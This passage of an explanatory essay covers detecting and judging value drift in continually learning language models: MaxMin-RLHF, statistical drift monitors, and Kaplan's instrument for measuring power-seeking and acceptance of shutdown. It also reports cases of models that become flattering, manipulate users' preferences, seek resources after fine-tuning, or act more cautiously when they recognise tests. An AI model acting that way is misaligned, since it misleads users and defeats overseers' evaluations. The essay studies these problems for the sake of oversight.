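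Their remedy, MaxMin-RLHF, groups users by their choices. It assigns each user to whichever of several reward models best predicts that user's ratings, refits each reward model to its users, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Training then improves the language model for whichever group it currently serves worst. In one test with a 7-billion-parameter model, the model given standard training on the ten-to-one data beat the original in 45% of comparisons by the minority's standards and 55% by the majority's. The model trained with MaxMin-RLHF beat the original in 60% and 57.5%. The test used only 50 prompts, and GPT-4 both simulated the users and judged the comparisons.

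Helping a minority is easiest when the majority gives up little. In another of Chakraborty and colleagues' experiments, the majority wanted positive film reviews and didn't care about length, while the minority wanted short ones and didn't care about tone. Short, positive reviews satisfied both. On a single value question, a gain for one group is often a loss for the other. In the opening example, a model that minimizes its distance from the worst-served group ends up halfway between the two groups.

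| Rule | Model's position | Distance from the thousand | Distance from the fifty | Average distance over all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Mean | 0.333 | 0.03 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| Serve the worst-off group | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

The last rule gives the fifty as much influence as they would have got by sending twenty times as much feedback. Their number doesn't matter, so five users would have the same effect if the method recognised them as a group. A group can also gain by exaggerating. If it wanted 0.60, it could claim to want 0.90, and the midpoint would be exactly 0.60. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that MaxMin-RLHF isn't strategyproof. Later work has looked for alternatives. *MPO* (2025) says that MaxMin-RLHF has notable practical limitations, and instead combines models trained for different preferences.

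If a developer uses the median, the assistant can't learn from a few people who know or need something that others don't. Protecting the worst-served group instead removes most of the resistance to campaigns and may make the assistant much worse for the majority. Compromises such as clipping or moderate extra weight for minorities reduce both problems but eliminate neither, and Acemoglu and colleagues' results suggest that extra weight can itself make matters worse.

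The choice is easier if the model can treat users differently. Fifty people who need plainer language can get it in their own conversations without affecting the thousand. That doesn't help when the fifty object to what the assistant tells everyone else, as the doctors would. The developer then has to look at their reasons as well as their ratings to find out whether they are right.

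## How can a developer tell harmful drift from noise and from legitimate change?

A developer has to establish that a model's values have changed before asking whether the change is justified. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so two measurements of an unchanged model will differ by chance. A developer can use statistical tests to separate drift from this noise, but not to judge whether a real change is for the worse.

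### Small steps and a fixed baseline

Suppose a model flatters the user in 20% of its answers to a set of test prompts, and the developer wants to notice a rise to 23%. The number of answers it must collect from each version is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real rise. In this case n is about 2,900.

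The difference between the rates is squared, so smaller changes require far more answers. The table shows what happens if flattery rises by 0.1 percentage points at each five-hour checkpoint.

| Checkpoints since the baseline | Time | Flattery rate | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 hours | 20.1% | 2.5 million |
| 10 | 2 days | 21% | 26,000 |
| 30 | 6 days | 23% | 2,900 |
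| 144 | 30 days | 34% | 150 |

Comparing each checkpoint only with the previous one always falls in the first row, and a developer who does this would miss a rise of 14 points in a month. A developer who compares each checkpoint with a fixed baseline would probably detect the drift within a week.

Frequent testing creates a different problem. With about 1,750 checkpoints a year and a 5% false alarm rate, a model that never changed would still set off about 88 alarms. Cumulative-sum monitoring, which the statistician E. S. Page devised in the 1950s for factory inspection, reduces false alarms by adding up evidence over time. The developer keeps a running total

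S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + z(t) − 0.5)

where z(t) is how far checkpoint t scores above the baseline, in standard errors (the typical size of a chance variation). If nothing has changed, z(t) averages zero and the 0.5 keeps pulling the total back down. If the rate has really risen, small excesses accumulate until the total passes a limit.

With a limit of 5, an unchanged model sets off a false alarm about twice a year. With 500 answers per checkpoint, the drift in the example would typically push the total past the limit after about 20 checkpoints, or four days, when the rate is 22%. A single test on 500 answers would detect a rise that small only about one time in five. The baseline has to be much more precise than the later measurements, because if it is too low by one standard error, the total rises even without drift and usually passes the limit within about ten checkpoints.

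### An instrument with a known precision

In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) argues that most studies of drift report a single rate without the error analysis needed to interpret it. Kaplan instead measures three tendencies: whether a model declines resources and access it doesn't need, whether it accepts being stopped or modified, and whether it refuses harmful requests. The test uses 30 questions for each of the first two, each worded six ways, and 35 harmful requests for the third. Another language model classifies the answers.

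Each model answers every question twice. Both sets of answers come from the same model, so any difference between them is noise. On the questions about resources, the difference was statistically significant in 2 of 40 cases, the number expected by chance.

Kaplan then created drift of known strength by training two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical answers and varying how many were subtly harmful. For comparison, Kaplan trained a model on correct answers to the same questions. This control is important because harmless training also changes a model. Training on correct advice alone lowered Llama's refusal rate for harmful requests by 19 percentage points.

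The smallest drift the instrument could reliably detect was about 3 points at best, 6.5 to 11 points for models whose answers varied more, and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests. The classifier caused only 2% to 16% of the variability, so adding questions would improve precision more than using a better classifier. Answers to different wordings of the same question also tend to agree, which multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A similar effect in the flattery example would raise the required number of answers from 2,900 to almost 9,000.

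Qwen3.5-9B can reason in writing before it answers, and doing so hid most of the drift. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between how often it declined unneeded resources and how often the model trained on correct advice did.

| Harmful share of the training answers | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 |
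| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 |

A developer who tested only with reasoning on could therefore pass a model that had changed a great deal. An overall score can also hide drift in a single value. In a preliminary run, the average over seven tendencies hardly moved, while the score for declining unneeded resources fell by about 18 points. Tracking each value separately avoids this problem, but keeping running totals for twenty values would produce about 40 false alarms a year.

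Even the unmodified model's scores varied by up to 3 points between servers, so it is safer to rerun the original model beside each new checkpoint than to rely on a stored score. Kaplan's experiments used one round of training on deliberately harmful data, so they don't show how well the instrument would detect drift from thousands of small updates based on users' reactions.

### Whose feedback moved the model?

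Once developers know that a model has drifted, they can look for the cause by training two copies from the same starting point. They train one on all the feedback and the other with one group's feedback replaced by feedback from other users, so that both copies get the same amount of training. The difference between the copies is that group's direct effect.

Under the averaging rule, that difference after one update is ηw(u_G − u_R), where w is the group's training weight, u_G is its average position and u_R is everyone else's. If a group at 1 supplies 5% of the signal, the others are at 0.30 and η is 0.10, the copies differ by only 0.0035, which is far too small to measure. Over 50 updates, the difference grows to 0.035, and about 2,800 answers from each copy would usually be enough to detect it.

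The developer should choose the groups before looking at the results. If it tests 100 groups at the 5% level, about five will seem responsible by chance. The groups' combined effect may also differ from the sum of their separate effects, as in the poisoning experiments where extra clean data made poisoned data more powerful.

A more serious problem is that leaving out a group's feedback doesn't remove its influence on other users. In the earlier example of a stubborn group that supplies 10% of the signal, the model rises from 0.30 to 0.68 in 85 days, and the other users follow it to 0.65. If the developer retrains the original model on only the other users' recorded feedback, the retrained model still reaches about 0.64. By comparing the two models, the developer would attribute only 0.04 of the 0.38 rise to the group, although the group caused all of it.

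### Tests that expire

Tests before release are informative only if people use the model the developer tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes how a coding assistant could start to behave differently than it did in testing, without any attack. Users object when it refuses a request, and many of them have a legitimate reason, such as testing their own company's security. The assistant learns that objections are usually justified and gradually refuses less. It might also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them.

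The Initiative suggests four responses, none of them fully developed:

- a limit on how far the model may move from the version that evaluators tested, with automatic retesting beyond it
- detailed logs of what the model learned
- a separation between stable parts that hold safety behaviour and parts that learn
- continuous oversight by regulators in place of a single approval

The limit on drift needs a fixed baseline too, or a series of small approved changes could add up to a large one.

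The Initiative also hopes that developers will learn to monitor the internal mechanisms behind safe behaviour, because this might reveal decay before it affects answers. But Kaplan found that training on correct medical advice, which made the model behave no worse, moved an internal measure of power-seeking about twice as far as the harmful content added afterwards. Internal readings can show that a model has changed, but developers need a harmless comparison to tell whether the change is bad.

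In the 2026 slides *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Chan says that repeating the full set of tests at every checkpoint would cost too much with current methods. Chan adds that a model may adapt to repeated tests, especially if they enter its training data. Keeping test conversations out of that data would reduce this risk.

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues) proposes testing how a system learns as well as how it behaves at release. Evaluators would run copies of the system through long series of sessions with real or simulated users, pausing the learning at intervals to measure behaviour. They would then train a monitor on the recorded trajectories to forecast how a deployed system will change.

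Such forecasts fail if tiny differences in experience grow into large differences in behaviour, or if the system has several possible end points and the trials reach only some of them. The second problem would arise under bounded confidence, where trials from one starting position could miss a whole camp, but not under plain averaging with fixed users, which has a single end point. Any further trial could reveal another end point, so no number of trials can prove that all of them have been found.

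Pacchiardi and colleagues therefore recommend building systems that are easier to forecast. For example, developers could choose update rules that make different learning paths converge, or add circuit-breakers that pause or undo learning when forecasts become unreliable. But a predictable system can still end up with bad values. If an averaging model has no anchor, and 1% of its users are stubborn while the rest only follow the model, it moves quite predictably to the position of the stubborn 1%.

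Laws face the same difficulty. In *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (2025), Wilf-Townsend points out that parts of the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 apply to models according to the computing power used to train them. Training compute is a less reliable guide to what a model can do if the model keeps learning after release. An audit before release also can't cover abilities or habits the model acquires later.

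Continued learning also makes liability harder to assign. In Wilf-Townsend's example, a developer prevents its model from discriminating by race, another company adapts the model for insurers, and an insurance agent's everyday use unintentionally makes it discriminate. The agent causes the change but is the least able of the three to foresee it. The problem is greater when each user has a separate version than when all users share one assistant, because the developer of a shared assistant makes every update and can test the result. Wilf-Townsend expects pressure for continuous monitoring, but warns that monitoring each user's version could threaten privacy.

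### Who should set the anchor?

When monitoring shows a real change, the developer must decide whether to reverse it. A strong anchor would have prevented the change, but it also preserves the developer's mistakes and the views of the time when it was set. If someone had built an assistant in 1950 and fixed its views on women's work, every later improvement in those views would have counted as drift. Having no anchor isn't neutral either, because the outcome then depends on who gives the most feedback.

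The case for fixed principles is still good on some questions. Whether an assistant tells people unwelcome truths arguably shouldn't depend on how many of them click thumbs-down. Fixed principles also let users know what to expect and make one organisation answerable for the result. The drawback is greatest where users mostly follow the assistant. In the earlier example, an anchor held the model at 0.04 although every user's own preference was 0.80.

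An anchor can be stronger for some questions than for others, which in the averaging rule means a larger κ for those questions. Chan compares values to the philosopher W. V. Quine's web of beliefs, in which people hold central beliefs tightly and revise outer ones easily, and asks whether a model could learn in the same way.

OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, makes a similar distinction. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a new version on 29 October 2026, organised around five values, including honesty and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the revision drops most rules about style, which should now adapt to what people prefer. The revision keeps a stronger default of approaching questions objectively. Users can ask for a particular perspective,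 but the model shouldn't infer that they want one just because it thinks they would like to hear it, which rules out much of what it could learn from thumbs-up clicks.

If a developer publishes its model's principles, they can change in the open. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, call OpenAI's Model Spec a living document that evolves with community feedback, and present tests of how well models follow it. Outsiders can also compare versions, as Mowshowitz (2026) did in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finding the new one similar to the old in philosophy and practice. Nobody could review a change in a model's weights this way. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models serves a similar purpose; the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), describes it as a set of written principles that guides the models' behaviour and makes the values behind that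 behaviour more transparent.

Open revision has limits. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can "access, understand, and help shape", but OpenAI still writes the Spec and sets its boundaries. An organised group could dominate a public consultation just as it could dominate ratings. The Spec also describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, and OpenAI says they do not yet fully reflect it. Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) write in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs* that developers have little independent guidance on writing such documents.

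The order of events also helps distinguish legitimate change from drift. A change is deliberate when a developer revises its written principles and then retrains the model to follow them. If the developer notices that the model has become more flattering and then edits the principles to permit flattery, it is approving drift that has already happened. Dated versions of the principles and a log of the model's test scores would let outsiders check which came first.

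A third possibility is to accept changes that users would endorse on reflection. The developer could show a sample of users the old and new answers side by side, with arguments for each and time to think, and ask which they would want the assistant to give. This would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery. It takes much more work than counting clicks, so it suits a few important changes better than every update. It also assumes that the assistant has not already shaped the users' judgment.

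### When the model has changed what people want

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily. The assistant has learned that soothing her worries leads to higher satisfaction than encouraging good habits, so it supports her unhealthy eating. Alice ends up truly satisfied and would endorse the result if asked, but her earlier self would have been horrified.

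Carroll and colleagues define a system's influence on a person's preferences relative to how those preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing. They compare eight rules for deciding which preferences a system should serve, five of which are in the table.

| Preferences that count | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
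| Those the person has at the end | Rewards any influence that works |
| Those the person had at the start | Can lock in early mistakes |
| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve on them |
| All those the person could come to have | Often permits the system to do nothing |

A numerical example also illustrates the first weakness. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and rates the first one at −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one at +100. His total rating is positive after the third, so a system that maximizes the sum of his ratings as he gives them will turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Training on users' current reactions creates the same incentive if it rewards long-term results.

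Using only Bob's starting preferences would protect him here. But if he had started as a believer, the system would keep him a believer even if he later had doubts. Asking him about his preferences again from time to time might not help, because by then he may want to stay as he is.

The last rule in the table, which Carroll and colleagues call unambiguous desirability, permits only behaviour that is at least as good as the system doing nothing under every preference the person could have. If users have moved from 0.30 to 0.65 under a model's influence, moving the model from 0.30 to 0.50 would suit their current preferences but not their earlier ones, so the rule would block it. In Bob's case, the rule permits the system only to do nothing.

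All eight rules either allow undesirable influence or are too cautious. Carroll and colleagues still think acceptable compromises are possible, since people help each other without a complete theory of changing preferences.

### Separating learning from capture

Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence suggests testing whether a change still happens when the developer removes the model's own effect on users. Qiu and colleagues suggested a randomised experiment that could provide the comparison, in which a separate group of people doesn't receive the updates. If values vary between people with a standard deviation of 0.20, about 700 people in each group would be enough to detect a difference of 0.03. The developer can also retrain the original model on only the separate group's feedback to see whether it still changes.

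This test can't tell manipulation from good teaching, because both disappear when the assistant's influence does. A developer can also give the separate group the arguments for the change from another source. The table shows idealised results for three cases in which users started at 0.30.

| Cause of the change | Users with the updates | Users without them | Users without them, after reading the arguments |
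|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence that reaches everyone | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Good reasons that people first heard from the assistant | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.65 |
| A stubborn group's feedback | 0.65 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Real results would be less clear, and persuasive arguments aren't always sound. A campaign that persuades people as well as the assistant would look like legitimate change. The developer could ask independent experts to check factual claims, but would have to rely on people's considered judgment for pure questions of value.

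Developers can run two other checks without a separate group. First, they can count each person once and see whether the change remains, since a change that depends on a few heavy users has narrow support. Narrow support doesn't prove that a change is wrong, because a correction from doctors who warn against a popular but dangerous answer would also fail this check. Second, developers can test whether the model has changed on questions its users never raised. Kaplan's models trained only on medical advice, yet they became more inclined to seek resources. If feedback about tone had a similar side effect, nobody could defend it as something users had taught the model.

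The comparison group has to be chosen carefully. An older version of the assistant still influences the people who keep using it, which may hold them near its values and make the updates' effect look larger than it is. People who use no assistant avoid this problem, but they may differ from users in other ways. The developer also has to start early, because once most people have used the assistant or talked to someone who has, it may be impossible to find out what they would have thought without it.
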